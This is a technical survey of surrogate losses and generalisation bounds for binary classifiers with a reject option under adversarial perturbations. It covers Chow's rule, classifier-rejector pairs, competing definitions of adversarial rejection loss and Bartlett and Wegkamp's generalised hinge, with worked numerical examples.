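# Surrogate losses and generalisation bounds for adversarially robust classification with a reject option

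## Classification, rejection and adversarial perturbations

Binary classification assigns an input one of two labels, conventionally −1 and +1. The labels might record whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a file is malicious. A program learns to assign them from examples that are already labelled. Two extensions address settings where errors have serious consequences. A classifier with a reject option may decline to label an input and incur a fixed penalty, typically because a person or a further test can take over. An adversarially robust classifier must keep giving the right label when someone makes a small, deliberate change to the input.

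Work on rejection goes back to C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970, and interest in it had revived by 2021, when Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues surveyed the field in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. Work on adversarial perturbations grew rapidly after 2013. The theory of classifiers that combine rejection with adversarial robustness is small and recent, and nearly all of it relies on a surrogate loss, a function that is easier to minimise than the target loss and is used in its place.

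### Risk and the zero-one loss

An input $x$ is a list of $D$ numbers, such as pixel brightnesses, and labelled inputs $(x, y)$ arrive at random from a distribution that the learner does not know. A classifier is a real-valued function $f$, and the sign of $f(x)$ is the label it gives. The margin $y f(x)$ is positive when that label is right. The zero-one loss charges 1 for a wrong label and nothing for a right one:

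$$\ell_{01}(f; x, y) = \mathbf{1}\{y f(x) \le 0\},$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 if it does not. The risk of $f$ is its expected loss over the whole distribution, which for the zero-one loss is the probability of an error on a new input. The learner cannot compute this and has to make do with the training risk, the average loss over a sample of $n$ labelled inputs.

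The training risk under the zero-one loss is hard to minimise directly. Most training methods use gradient descent, which calculates how the loss changes as each parameter moves slightly, then moves all the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. The zero-one loss is flat almost everywhere and jumps where an input crosses the decision boundary. As Frank (2025) points out in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, its derivative is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent has no direction to follow.

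Finding an accurate classifier can be computationally intractable even when one exists. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) proved this in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* for halfspaces, the classifiers that split the input space along a flat boundary, on data made of yes/no features. Suppose that a simple conjunction ("feature 3 is on and feature 8 is off") labels 99% of the examples correctly. Any such conjunction is also a halfspace, so a halfspace with 99% accuracy exists. Finding one that gets even 51% right is still NP-hard. This means that no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every data set unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Getting 50% takes no learning, since one can always answer with the more common label. This is a worst-case result, and efficient methods do exist for data that some halfspace labels perfectly, but real data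 are seldom like that.

### The reject option and Chow's rule

Write $\eta(x)$ for the probability that the label is +1 given the input $x$. Where $\eta(x)$ is close to 1/2, both labels really do occur, and no amount of data or computing power will produce a reliable answer. Those are the inputs a reject option is for. (Hendrickx and colleagues' survey separates this "ambiguity" rejection from "novelty" rejection, which targets inputs unlike the training data. The cost-based theory deals with ambiguity.)

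Let a wrong label cost 1, a right label 0 and a rejection $c$. For a fixed input, the answer +1 costs $1-\eta$ on average, because the true label is −1 with that probability. The answer −1 costs $\eta$. Rejecting costs $c$ whatever the label turns out to be. The better of the two labels therefore costs $\min\{\eta, 1-\eta\}$, and the best possible classifier rejects exactly when

$$\min\{\eta(x),\, 1-\eta(x)\} > c .$$

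This is Chow's rule (Chow, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, 1970). At equality, predicting and rejecting have the same expected loss, so counting the tie as a rejection, as most authors do, leaves the risk unchanged.

With $c = 0.2$, the classifier should reject when $\eta$ is between 0.2 and 0.8, answer +1 above that range and answer −1 below it. At $\eta = 0.7$ the best label is wrong 30% of the time, so rejecting, with a loss of 0.2, is better. At $\eta = 0.9$ the label +1 is wrong only 10% of the time, so answering is better. Suppose four equally common kinds of input have $\eta$ equal to 0.05, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.95. A classifier that must always answer has a risk of at least $(0.05 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.05)/4 = 0.2$. Chow's rule rejects the middle two kinds and reduces the risk to $(0.05 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.05)/4 = 0.125$. However, it leaves half of the inputs unanswered, and these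 rejections account for 0.1 of the 0.125.

The reject option is nontrivial only when the rejection cost $c$ lies between 0 and 1/2. At $c = 0$, rejecting every input incurs no loss. Above 1/2, rejecting is never optimal, because the more likely label is wrong at most half the time. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, assume that the user knows $c$ in advance. In medicine, it would reflect the cost of additional tests and of delay. They also interpret $c$ as the highest probability of error that the user will tolerate on an input that the classifier labels.

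To apply Chow's rule, a learner only has to determine, for each input, whether $\eta$ is above or below $c$ and $1-c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with $c = 0.2$, where the rule predicts +1 whether $\eta$ is 0.88 or 0.96. One can estimate $\eta$ everywhere and plug the estimate into the rule, but learning the decision directly is an easier task.

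### Two ways to represent rejection

Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection*, train two functions together: a classifier $f$, whose sign gives the label, and a rejector $r$, which rejects the input when $r(x) \le 0$. The reject-option loss of the pair is

$$\ell_c(f, r; x, y) = \mathbf{1}\{y f(x) \le 0\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x) > 0\} + c\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x) \le 0\}.$$

The strict inequality in the first term matters because, with $r(x) \ge 0$ instead, a misclassified input with $r(x) = 0$ would incur both penalties. Its loss would be $1 + c$, which is more than any outcome is supposed to incur. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020), which extended this pair to the adversarial setting, prints the condition as $r(x) \ge 0$.

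The older formulation, which Bartlett and Wegkamp use, is single-score rejection. The classifier uses one function $f$ and a threshold $\rho$, and rejects when $|f(x)| \le \rho$. The loss becomes $\mathbf{1}\{y f(x) < -\rho\} + c\,\mathbf{1}\{|f(x)| \le \rho\}$. This is the special case of the pair in which $r(x) = |f(x)| - \rho$.

If $f$ can be any function, the single score is enough to reproduce Chow's rule. Since $\min\{\eta, 1-\eta\} = 1/2 - |\eta - 1/2|$, setting $f(x) = \eta(x) - 1/2$ means that Chow's rule rejects when $|f(x)|$ is below the threshold $\rho = 1/2 - c$ (0.3 when $c = 0.2$).

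The difference appears once $f$ has to come from a limited family. A linear score on a line rejects an interval centred on the point where the label flips, but the uncertain inputs may lie elsewhere. Cortes and colleagues draw such a case in one dimension. In a simple numerical example, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 3. Labels are random below 1, with either label equally likely, then all −1 between 1 and 2 and all +1 above 2. The linear pair $f(x) = x - 2$ and $r(x) = x - 1$ rejects the inputs below 1 and labels the rest correctly, for a risk of $c/3$, or about 0.067 at $c = 0.2$. A single linear score cannot match this, because if it rejects only inputs below 1, its label also flips there and it mislabels one of the two predictable regions. Its best option is to reject everything from 0 to 2, including the predictable inputs between 1 and 2, for a risk of $2c/3$, or about 0.133.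 Without rejection, its lowest risk is about 0.167.

Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, reports more generally that rejection by thresholding a score is usually suboptimal unless the underlying predictor is already the best possible one. The size of the gap depends on the functions available. It can be a factor of two for linear models, as above, while a very flexible family may close it. A drawback of the pair is that the learner must fit two functions from the same sample.

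Despite the similar name, Mao's "score-based" abstention differs from single-score rejection because it adds a separate score for a rejection label and rejects when that score is the highest. It has a similar weakness, however. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) constructs a problem that a predictor and a rejector solve easily but that score-based abstention can solve only with more complex functions.

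Both formulations also appear in the adversarial literature. Kato and colleagues use the pair, whereas Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2024) use a single score in *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*. Results for one formulation do not automatically hold for the other.

### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that an attacker chooses to make the classifier fail, and that is small enough not to change the input's true label. The standard model lets the attacker replace $x$ with any $x'$ such that $\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$, where the norm determines which changes count as small. Kato and colleagues use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which lets every coordinate change by up to $\varepsilon$. Shah and colleagues use the $\ell_2$ norm, which limits the Euclidean length of the change to $\varepsilon$.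 The attacker is usually assumed to know the model completely, which is called the "white-box" assumption.

Finding a damaging perturbation can take little computation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and shifts every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. One network in the paper's experiments misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

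An ordinary reject option would miss most of these errors, so rejection has to take the attacker into account from the start. If confidence averages 97.6%, its average shortfall from certainty is 0.024, so at most $0.024/0.2 = 12\%$ of the errors can have had a confidence of 0.8 or less. A rule that rejects below 0.8, the right threshold for $c = 0.2$ if the confidences were calibrated, would have accepted at least 88% of them.

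Adversarial training does so for ordinary classification by putting the attack inside the training objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem, which for a sample of size $n$ and a loss $L$ reads

$$\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\| \le \varepsilon} L(f; x_i', y_i).$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the worst allowed version of each training input for the current $f$. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts $f$ to do better on those versions. In practice, the program alternates between perturbing a batch of inputs and taking a gradient step on the perturbed batch. For the perturbing step, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient-sign steps and moves the input back to within $\varepsilon$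 of the original whenever a step takes it beyond that distance.

The formulation is attractive because if the inner maximum, the loss under the worst allowed perturbation, is small, then no allowed attack succeeds, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. This guarantee holds only for the true maximum, however, and projected gradient descent on a neural network finds a high loss that may not be the highest.

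Adversarial training also leaves many errors. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, correctly classified 46% of test images under their strongest attack. Kato and colleagues start from this difficulty and suggest that, if no flexible model can label every perturbed input correctly, a model may do better to abstain on the worst ones. The goal is then to minimise the adversarial reject-option loss, which is the largest reject-option loss that the attacker can cause within distance $\varepsilon$.

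### The hinge loss and the demands on a surrogate

Both the reject-option loss and its adversarial version consist of jumps, like the zero-one loss, and both are as awkward to minimise. The usual way out for the zero-one loss is the hinge loss, familiar from support vector machines. For a margin $z = y f(x)$ it is

$$\phi(z) = \max\{0,\, 1 - z\}.$$

The hinge loss is 0 at a margin of 2, 0.5 at a margin of 0.5 even though the label is right, and 2 at a margin of −1. It is never below the zero-one loss. It is also convex, meaning that between any two points on its graph, the graph never rises above the straight line joining them. For a linear classifier, this makes the average training loss convex in the weights, so gradient methods cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

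A surrogate must be easy to minimise, and its value on the training data must also generalise. A function that memorises the $n$ training labels has a training risk of zero but may do no better than chance on new inputs. A generalisation bound limits, with a stated probability, how far the true risk can exceed the training risk. The bound tightens as $n$ grows and loosens as the class of functions gets richer. Rademacher complexity, a common measure of richness, is based on how well the class can fit random signs.

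Then there is the question of whether the minimiser of the surrogate is the classifier one wanted. Calibration is the property that, input by input, a nearly minimal surrogate risk forces a nearly minimal target risk. The hinge loss has it with respect to the zero-one loss. At an input with probability $\eta$, a score $t$ between −1 and 1 has an expected hinge loss of

$$\eta(1-t) + (1-\eta)(1+t) = 1 - (2\eta - 1)\,t,$$

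and scores outside that range never do better. The minimum is at $t = 1$ when $\eta > 1/2$ and at $t = -1$ when $\eta < 1/2$, so the minimiser always has the right sign. A score with the wrong sign also pays for it. If $\eta > 1/2$ and $t$ is between −1 and 0, the expected hinge loss exceeds its minimum by $(2\eta-1)(1-t)$, which is at least $2\eta - 1$, the excess probability of error. A score below −1 does worse still. Averaged over inputs, the excess zero-one risk is never larger than the excess hinge risk, an inequality that Bartlett and Wegkamp credit to Zhang (2004).

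The same calculation rules out the ordinary hinge loss as a surrogate for the reject-option loss, which needs one with a different shape. The hinge's ideal score is +1 whether $\eta$ is 0.55 or 0.99, so no threshold on $|f(x)|$ can separate the two cases. Yet at $c = 0.2$, Chow's rule rejects the first and predicts a label for the second.

None of these properties implies the others. A loss that equals zero everywhere is trivial to minimise and generalises perfectly, but a classifier learns nothing from it. The zero-one loss is perfectly calibrated to itself, but nobody can minimise it efficiently. Shah and colleagues note that for a restricted family, such as linear classifiers, calibration is necessary but not sufficient for consistency, the guarantee that driving the surrogate risk to its minimum within the family also drives the target risk to its minimum within the family. Calibration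 is not sufficient because a single set of weights has to produce the scores at all inputs, and the best score at one input may be incompatible with the best score at another.

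## What the adversarial reject-option loss counts

An attacker can harm a classifier with a reject option in two ways. A perturbation may produce a wrong label that the system accepts, or it may force a rejection of an input that the classifier would otherwise have labelled correctly. Researchers agree on how to count the first kind of harm but not the second. Kato and colleagues charge the same cost $c$ for every rejection, whether or not anyone has perturbed the input. Their adversarial reject-option loss is

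$$\tilde\ell_c(f, r; x, y) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \ell_c(f, r; x', y).$$

### The three values of the loss

At any one input, $\ell_c$ equals 0, $c$ or 1, so its maximum does too:

- It is 1 if the pair accepts and mislabels some allowed $x'$, that is, if $r(x')>0$ and $yf(x')\le 0$.
- It is $c$ if there is no such $x'$ but the pair rejects at least one allowed $x'$.
- It is 0 if the pair accepts every allowed $x'$ and labels it correctly.

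The classifier and the rejector receive the same $x'$, so to cause a loss of 1 the attacker needs a single perturbed input that the classifier misclassifies and the rejector does not reject.

The condition printed by Kato and colleagues allows a double penalty at $r(x)=0$, which matters more when there is an attacker. Ordinary data rarely land on that boundary, but an attacker can move inputs onto it. Every input within $\varepsilon$ of a misclassified point on the boundary would then incur both costs, and there may be many such inputs. The strict inequality avoids this, as does defining the loss by cases. *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) defines the ordinary reject-option loss this way, as $c$ for a rejection and the zero-one loss otherwise.

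The loss can also be written as a weighted average of two yes/no outcomes. Let $A$ be the event that the pair accepts and mislabels some allowed $x'$. Let $B$ be the event that it rejects or mislabels some allowed $x'$. Since $A$ implies $B$,

$$\tilde\ell_c = (1-c)\,\mathbf{1}\{A\} + c\,\mathbf{1}\{B\}$$

takes the values 1, $c$ and 0 in the right places, and the adversarial risk is $(1-c)P(A) + cP(B)$. $P(B)$ is the usual robust error, with rejections counted as errors. Replacing every rejection with a label can't increase it, so a reject option never brings $P(B)$ below the robust error of the best ordinary classifier. If that error is 0.5 and $c=0.2$, no pair can have an adversarial risk below 0.1.

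Rejecting every input gives a risk of exactly $c$. One of the linear classifiers that Shah and colleagues trained on synthetic data with $c=0.2$ rejected every test input, so its loss was 0.2 at every attack radius they tried.

### Attacks on only one of the two functions

Kato and colleagues also mention, without a formula, an attacker who attacks only the classifier. If the rejector sees the original $x$ while the classifier sees $x'$, the loss becomes

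$$\mathbf{1}\{r(x)>0\}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{yf(x')\le 0\} + c\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)\le 0\}.$$

This would suit a system that uses data the attacker cannot alter, such as a separate sensor's reading, to decide whether to answer.

They describe this attack as weaker than the one in their main setting, but under this formula it can cause a larger loss. Suppose the pair accepts $x$ and labels it correctly, and $r$ would reject every perturbation that fools $f$. If both functions receive $x'$, $r$ rejects any $x'$ that fools $f$, so the loss is at most $c$. If $r$ receives only $x$, it accepts, $f$ mislabels $x'$, and the loss is 1. Their description does hold if both functions receive $x'$ and the attacker merely ignores $r$ when choosing it.

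In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) study the reverse case, where only the rejector sees the perturbed input. In learning to defer, a rejector sends each query to one of several agents, such as a model or a human specialist. An attacker might want to overload an agent, or to send more queries to a specialist who is paid per query and shares the proceeds with the attacker. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, an attack on the routing reduced an existing method's accuracy from 72.8% to 17.2%.

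Montreuil and colleagues define the worst case by maximising a separate term for each agent, which can overstate the damage. Take one model and one expert who is always right and charges $c$. Their formula then reduces to

$$c\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{some } x' \text{ goes to the expert}\} + \mathbf{1}\{\text{the model is wrong}\}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{some } x' \text{ goes to the model}\}.$$

If the model is wrong and the attacker can make the rejector either accept or reject, the loss adds up to $1+c$. But each query goes to only one agent, so the true worst-case loss is 1.

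### The single-score version

Shah and colleagues also take separate suprema, for single-score rejection. They first rewrite the reject-option loss as a weighted sum of two indicators and then let the attacker maximise each one:

$$(1-c)\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{yf(x')<-\rho\} \;+\; c\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{yf(x')\le\rho\}.$$

They adopt this form because the direct worst case is hard to analyse, and they claim only that it is at least as large. A short check shows that the two are equal. Both indicators fall from 1 to 0 as $yf(x')$ rises, so any $x'$ that makes the first equal 1 also makes the second equal 1. There are three cases:

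- If the attacker can push $yf(x')$ below $-\rho$, that single $x'$ costs 1, and the sum is $(1-c)+c=1$.
- If the attacker can push it to $\rho$ or lower but not below $-\rho$, the worst case is a rejection, and both expressions equal $c$.
- If the attacker can do neither, both are 0.

This requires no assumption about $f$. An indicator takes only the values 0 and 1, so some allowed $x'$ always attains its supremum.

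The equality depends on the inequality signs. Shah and colleagues first print the loss with $yf(x)\le-\rho$ in the term for errors, which gives an input with $yf(x)=-\rho$ a loss of $1+c$. With that version, their upper bound fails whenever the attacker can reach $-\rho$, because the bound never exceeds 1. Their rewritten loss has $yf(x)<\rho$ in its second term, which gives a rejection at $yf(x)=\rho$ zero loss. The display above uses the signs from their final definition, which avoid both problems.

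With a single continuous score, the loss depends only on the lowest margin $m$ that the attacker can reach. It is 1 when $m<-\rho$, $c$ when $-\rho\le m\le\rho$, and 0 when $m>\rho$. For a classifier-rejector pair, the lowest margin does not determine the loss, because $r$ may reject the perturbation that lowers the margin most.

### When rejecting a perturbed input is free

Other researchers treat the rejection of a perturbed input as a success. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, give the example of a diagnostic model that suspects an attack and asks for further tests. They minimise $R_{\text{nat}}+\lambda R_{\text{adv}}$. The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of unperturbed inputs that the classifier mislabels or rejects. The adversarial error $R_{\text{adv}}$, which is $P(A)$ above, is the share of inputs for which the attacker can get a wrong label accepted. The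 weight $\lambda$ expresses how much worse an adversarial error is than a natural error.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) combines the two into one criterion, the robust error with detection. An input counts as an error if the classifier rejects or mislabels the original $x$, or if it accepts and mislabels some allowed $x'$. Rejecting a perturbed input does not count as an error, but rejecting an unperturbed one counts as a full error, because otherwise a classifier could achieve zero error by rejecting everything.

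The option to reject has limited benefit even when rejection carries no penalty. Tramèr proves that a detector with a given robust error at radius $\varepsilon$ can be turned into an ordinary classifier with no greater robust error at radius $\varepsilon/2$. The classifier uses the detector's label if the detector accepts the input. Otherwise, it searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of the input for a point that the detector accepts and uses that point's label.

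Suppose the detector succeeds on $x$ and an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$. The search will succeed because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the perturbed input and the detector accepts it. Any point the search finds lies within $\varepsilon/2+\varepsilon/2=\varepsilon$ of $x$, so the detector labels it correctly. For a neural network this search is usually intractable, so the result does not give a practical way to build classifiers.

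A converse construction takes a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ and rejects any input within $\varepsilon/2$ of a point that the classifier labels differently. The proof requires a point halfway between the original input and the perturbed one. Such a point exists under every norm, but not under some of the other distances that Tramèr's statement allows.

The result can be used to check published claims. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=8/255$ would imply that a classifier, perhaps an impractically slow one, exists with 90% robust accuracy at $4/255$. The best classifier at the time had about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any then known. He takes this as a reason to doubt the claims, and later attacks broke many of those detectors.

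### Charging according to the size of the perturbation

Leaving rejection unpenalised can hide a serious weakness. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) tested CCAT, a training method for classifiers that reject low-confidence inputs, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. At an attack radius of 0.4, the classifier rejected only 1.82% of unperturbed inputs and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.50%. Yet for 99.30% of the test images, it rejected at least one perturbation no larger than 0.02, so an attacker could have disabled the system with almost invisible changes.

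Their alternative, the total robust loss, lets the cost of a rejection depend on the size $s=\|x'-x\|$ of the perturbation. For a rejection cost $\kappa(s)$ between 0 and 1, the loss on one input is the largest value that the attacker can obtain from

$$\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the classifier accepts and mislabels } x',\\ \kappa(\|x'-x\|) & \text{if it rejects } x',\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

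Chen and colleagues concentrate on costs that never increase with $s$, since a classifier ought to be able to label a slightly changed input, whereas rejection may be the best it can do with a heavily changed one. They use two forms:

$$\kappa_{\text{step}}(s)=\mathbf{1}\{s\le\alpha_0\varepsilon\}, \qquad \kappa_{\text{ramp}}(s)=\left(1-\frac{s}{\varepsilon}\right)^{t}.$$

Under the step cost, a rejection counts as a full error if the perturbation is at most a fraction $\alpha_0$ of the attack radius, and adds no loss if it is larger. Under the ramp cost, the loss for a rejection falls from 1 at zero perturbation to 0 at the attack radius, more quickly for larger $t$.

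Several of the earlier definitions are special cases of this loss. Setting $\alpha_0=0$ gives the robust error with detection, where rejection has a cost only on the original input. Setting $\alpha_0=1$ gives the ordinary robust error $P(B)$. A constant cost, $\kappa(s)=c$, gives the loss of Kato and colleagues. Chen and colleagues list Kato and colleagues among earlier authors who let a classifier reject perturbed inputs at no cost, but the maximum defined above assigns these rejections a cost of $c$.

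The choice of $\alpha_0$ can greatly change how methods compare. On MNIST at radius 0.3, CCAT's total robust loss was 0.168 with $\alpha_0=0$, 0.926 with $\alpha_0=0.05$ and 1.000 with $\alpha_0=0.1$. Over the same values, the loss of an adversarially trained network that rejected low-confidence inputs stayed between 0.084 and 0.085. The increase in CCAT's loss was therefore specific to small perturbations.

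Since the right cost may be unknown during development, Chen and colleagues suggest reporting the error for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, with $\alpha$ in place of $\alpha_0$. The total robust loss for any cost that falls from 1 at $s=0$ to 0 at $s=\varepsilon$ is then a weighted average of these errors. For the ramp, the weight at $\alpha$ is $t(1-\alpha)^{t-1}$, so $t=1$ gives the plain average and larger values of $t$ give more weight to small perturbations.

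They also show that rejection can remove the loss entirely in favourable cases. Suppose an ordinary classifier labels all unperturbed data correctly and every input is at least $3\varepsilon/4$ from its decision boundary. Add a rule that rejects anything within $\varepsilon/4$ of the boundary. A perturbation smaller than $\varepsilon/2$ leaves the input outside this band, with the right label. A larger one may carry it across the boundary, but by no more than $\varepsilon/4$, so the rule rejects it. The total robust loss is zero for any step cost with $\alpha_0<1/2$. Under the fixed-cost loss, the same rule costs $c$ for each input that an attacker can push into the band. (Chen and colleagues base a training method on this rule.)

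### One classifier under each definition

In this example, inputs lie on a line, with $f(x)=x$, $r(x)=|x|-0.6$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $c=0.2$. This is also single-score rejection with $\rho=0.6$, so the losses of Kato and colleagues and of Shah and colleagues coincide. The table gives the loss at five equally common inputs with label +1. The other half of the data is their mirror image, with label −1 and the same losses.

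| Input | Fixed cost $c$ | Attack on classifier only | Robust error with detection | Step, $\alpha_0=0.5$ | Ramp, $t=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x=1.2$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| $x=0.8$ | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| $x=0.5$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x=0$ | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Average without rejection | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

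At $x=0.8$, the attacker can reach any point from −0.2 to 1.8. The classifier mislabels the negative points, but the rejector rejects all of them, so the worst outcome is a rejection at the fixed cost. If the rejector is applied only to the original input, it accepts, and the loss is 1. The nearest rejected point is 0.2 away, so the cost is 0.8 under the ramp and 1 under the step. At $x=0$, the attacker can reach −1, which the rejector accepts and the classifier mislabels.

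The reject option nearly halves the average loss at a fixed cost, leaves it unchanged under this step cost and raises it slightly under the ramp. A change to the classifier can also improve it under one definition and worsen it under another. Widening the rejection band to $|x|\le 1$ lowers the fixed-cost average from 0.32 to 0.16, because the attacker can no longer push $x=0$ into an accepted error. The same change raises the robust error with detection from 0.40 to 0.60, because the classifier now rejects $x=0.8$ even when it is unperturbed.

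A fixed rejection cost suits a system that sends rejected inputs to a reviewer, if each review costs about the same and an attacker could waste the reviewer's time. The robust error with detection makes more sense for a security filter, if only attackers change inputs and blocking the changed inputs is the right response. A cost that depends on the size of the change is better if small changes also occur without an attacker, or if refusing to answer is itself a failure.

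How harmful a rejection is depends on what happens next, as two examples from self-driving cars show. Laidlaw and Feizi argue that a car unsure about an object can avoid it, stop safely or hand control to a person, all of which are much better than a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues point out that if a car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, the system may not know how to react and a person may have to adjust the speed, so they penalise the rejection.

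## Hinge losses for classification with rejection

Kato and colleagues obtained their adversarial surrogates by taking the worst case of existing non-adversarial hinge losses for classification with rejection. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the target is the plain reject-option loss. A surrogate for this loss must separate inputs the classifier should label from those it should reject, which the ordinary hinge loss cannot do.

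### The generalised hinge

Bartlett and Wegkamp repair this by making the hinge steeper for negative margins. For a single score with margin $z = yf(x)$, their loss has three linear pieces:

$$\phi_c(z) = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{1-c}{c}\,z & \text{if } z < 0,\\[4pt] 1 - z & \text{if } 0 \le z < 1,\\ 0 & \text{if } z \ge 1.\end{cases}$$

The left piece gets steeper as the penalty $c$ for rejecting decreases. It falls at a rate of 4 when $c = 0.2$ and 19 when $c = 0.05$. At $c = 1/2$ the rate is 1 and the loss is the ordinary hinge loss. The slopes increase from left to right, so the loss is convex.

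The kink at zero makes a score of zero attractive when the label is uncertain. At an input with probability $\eta$, a score $t$ between 0 and 1 has an expected loss of

$$\eta(1-t) + (1-\eta)\left(1 + \frac{1-c}{c}\,t\right) = 1 - t\left(1 - \frac{1-\eta}{c}\right).$$

Raising the score from 0 towards 1 therefore helps only if $1-\eta < c$, meaning that the label +1 is wrong less often than the user will tolerate. By symmetry, lowering the score towards −1 helps only if $\eta < c$. If neither condition holds, the best score is 0. Scores beyond ±1 never do better than ±1, so the minimiser takes only the values −1, 0 and +1. Rejecting when $|f(x)| \le \rho$ then reproduces Chow's rule for any threshold $\rho$ below 1.

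With $c = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.55$, a score of 0 has an expected loss of 1 and a score of +1 has 2.25, so the minimiser rejects. At $\eta = 0.99$, a score of +1 has an expected loss of 0.05, so the minimiser predicts the positive class. In general, the smallest expected loss is $\min\{\eta, 1-\eta, c\}/c$, which is $1/c$ times the expected loss of Chow's rule.

Training is no harder than for a support vector machine. The loss is the ordinary hinge plus $\frac{1-2c}{c}\max\{0,-z\}$, and minimising it with a limit on the size of $f$ is a convex program that standard software can solve.

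### Excess risk

A learner will only get close to the minimum, so the practical question is how much a small surplus of surrogate risk can cost. Write $R$ for the reject-option risk and $R_\phi$ for the risk under $\phi_c$, with stars for their minima over all measurable functions (in effect, all functions). Bartlett and Wegkamp prove that, for $0 < \rho \le 1/2$,

$$R(f) - R^* \;\le\; \frac{c}{\rho}\,\bigl(R_\phi(f) - R_\phi^*\bigr).$$

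The constant is smallest at $\rho = 1/2$, where it equals $2c$. Since $R_\phi^* = R^*/c$, a surrogate risk 1% above its minimum then guarantees a reject-option risk at most 2% above that of Chow's rule. One intermediate inequality in the paper mistakenly gives the factor as $\rho/c$, but its proof and the final theorem use $c/\rho$.

For thresholds between $1/2$ and $1-c$ they prove the same inequality with the constant 1. A short calculation improves on this and shows why $1/2$ is the best threshold:

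- Suppose Chow's rule rejects and $f$ answers +1 with a score above $\rho$. The extra cost is $1-\eta-c$. The surrogate exceeds its minimum by at least $\rho(1-\eta-c)/c$, so the ratio of the two is at most $c/\rho$.
- Suppose Chow's rule answers +1 and $f$ rejects. The extra cost is $c-(1-\eta)$ and the surrogate exceeds its minimum by at least $(1-\rho)(c-(1-\eta))/c$. The ratio is at most $c/(1-\rho)$.
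- If Chow's rule answers +1 and $f$ answers −1, the ratio is again at most $c/\rho$.

The constant is therefore $c/\min\{\rho, 1-\rho\}$, which rises from $2c$ at $\rho = 1/2$ to 1 at $\rho = 1-c$. Unwarranted answers add little to the surrogate risk when the threshold is low, and unwarranted rejections add little when it is high.

For thresholds up to $1-c$, the generalised hinge $\phi_c$ and the ordinary hinge are both upper bounds on the reject-option loss, and the ordinary hinge is the tighter of the two. Cortes and colleagues nevertheless report that algorithms built on tighter bounds did worse in their experiments than the generalised hinge. Calibration would explain this result, which is the opposite of what we would expect from tightness.

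### When the estimation error shrinks faster

Sampling noise usually makes the error of a learned classifier shrink like $n^{-1/2}$. Bartlett and Wegkamp show that it can shrink faster if $\eta$ is seldom close to the two values at which Chow's rule changes its decision. Their margin condition with exponent $\gamma > 0$ requires a constant $C$ such that, for every $t > 0$,

$$P\bigl(|\eta(X) - c| \le t\bigr) \le C t^{\gamma} \quad\text{and}\quad P\bigl(|\eta(X) - (1-c)| \le t\bigr) \le C t^{\gamma}.$$

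With a reject option, inputs with $\eta$ near 1/2 cause no difficulty because the right decision is clearly to reject them, although they are the hardest inputs for ordinary classification.

Under this condition, a score function with a small excess surrogate risk must be close to the ideal one on most inputs. Its excess loss then varies little across inputs, so a sample average estimates the mean accurately. For a finite class of bounded functions, the estimation error is of order $n^{-(1+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)}$. This rate is close to $n^{-1/2}$ when $\gamma$ is near 0 and approaches $1/n$ as $\gamma$ grows. At $\gamma = 1$, the case where $\eta(X)$ has a bounded density near $c$ and $1-c$, it is $n^{-2/3}$. For $n = 10{,}000$, ignoring constants, $n^{-1/2}$, $n^{-2/3}$ and $1/n$ are about 0.01, 0.002 and 0.0001.

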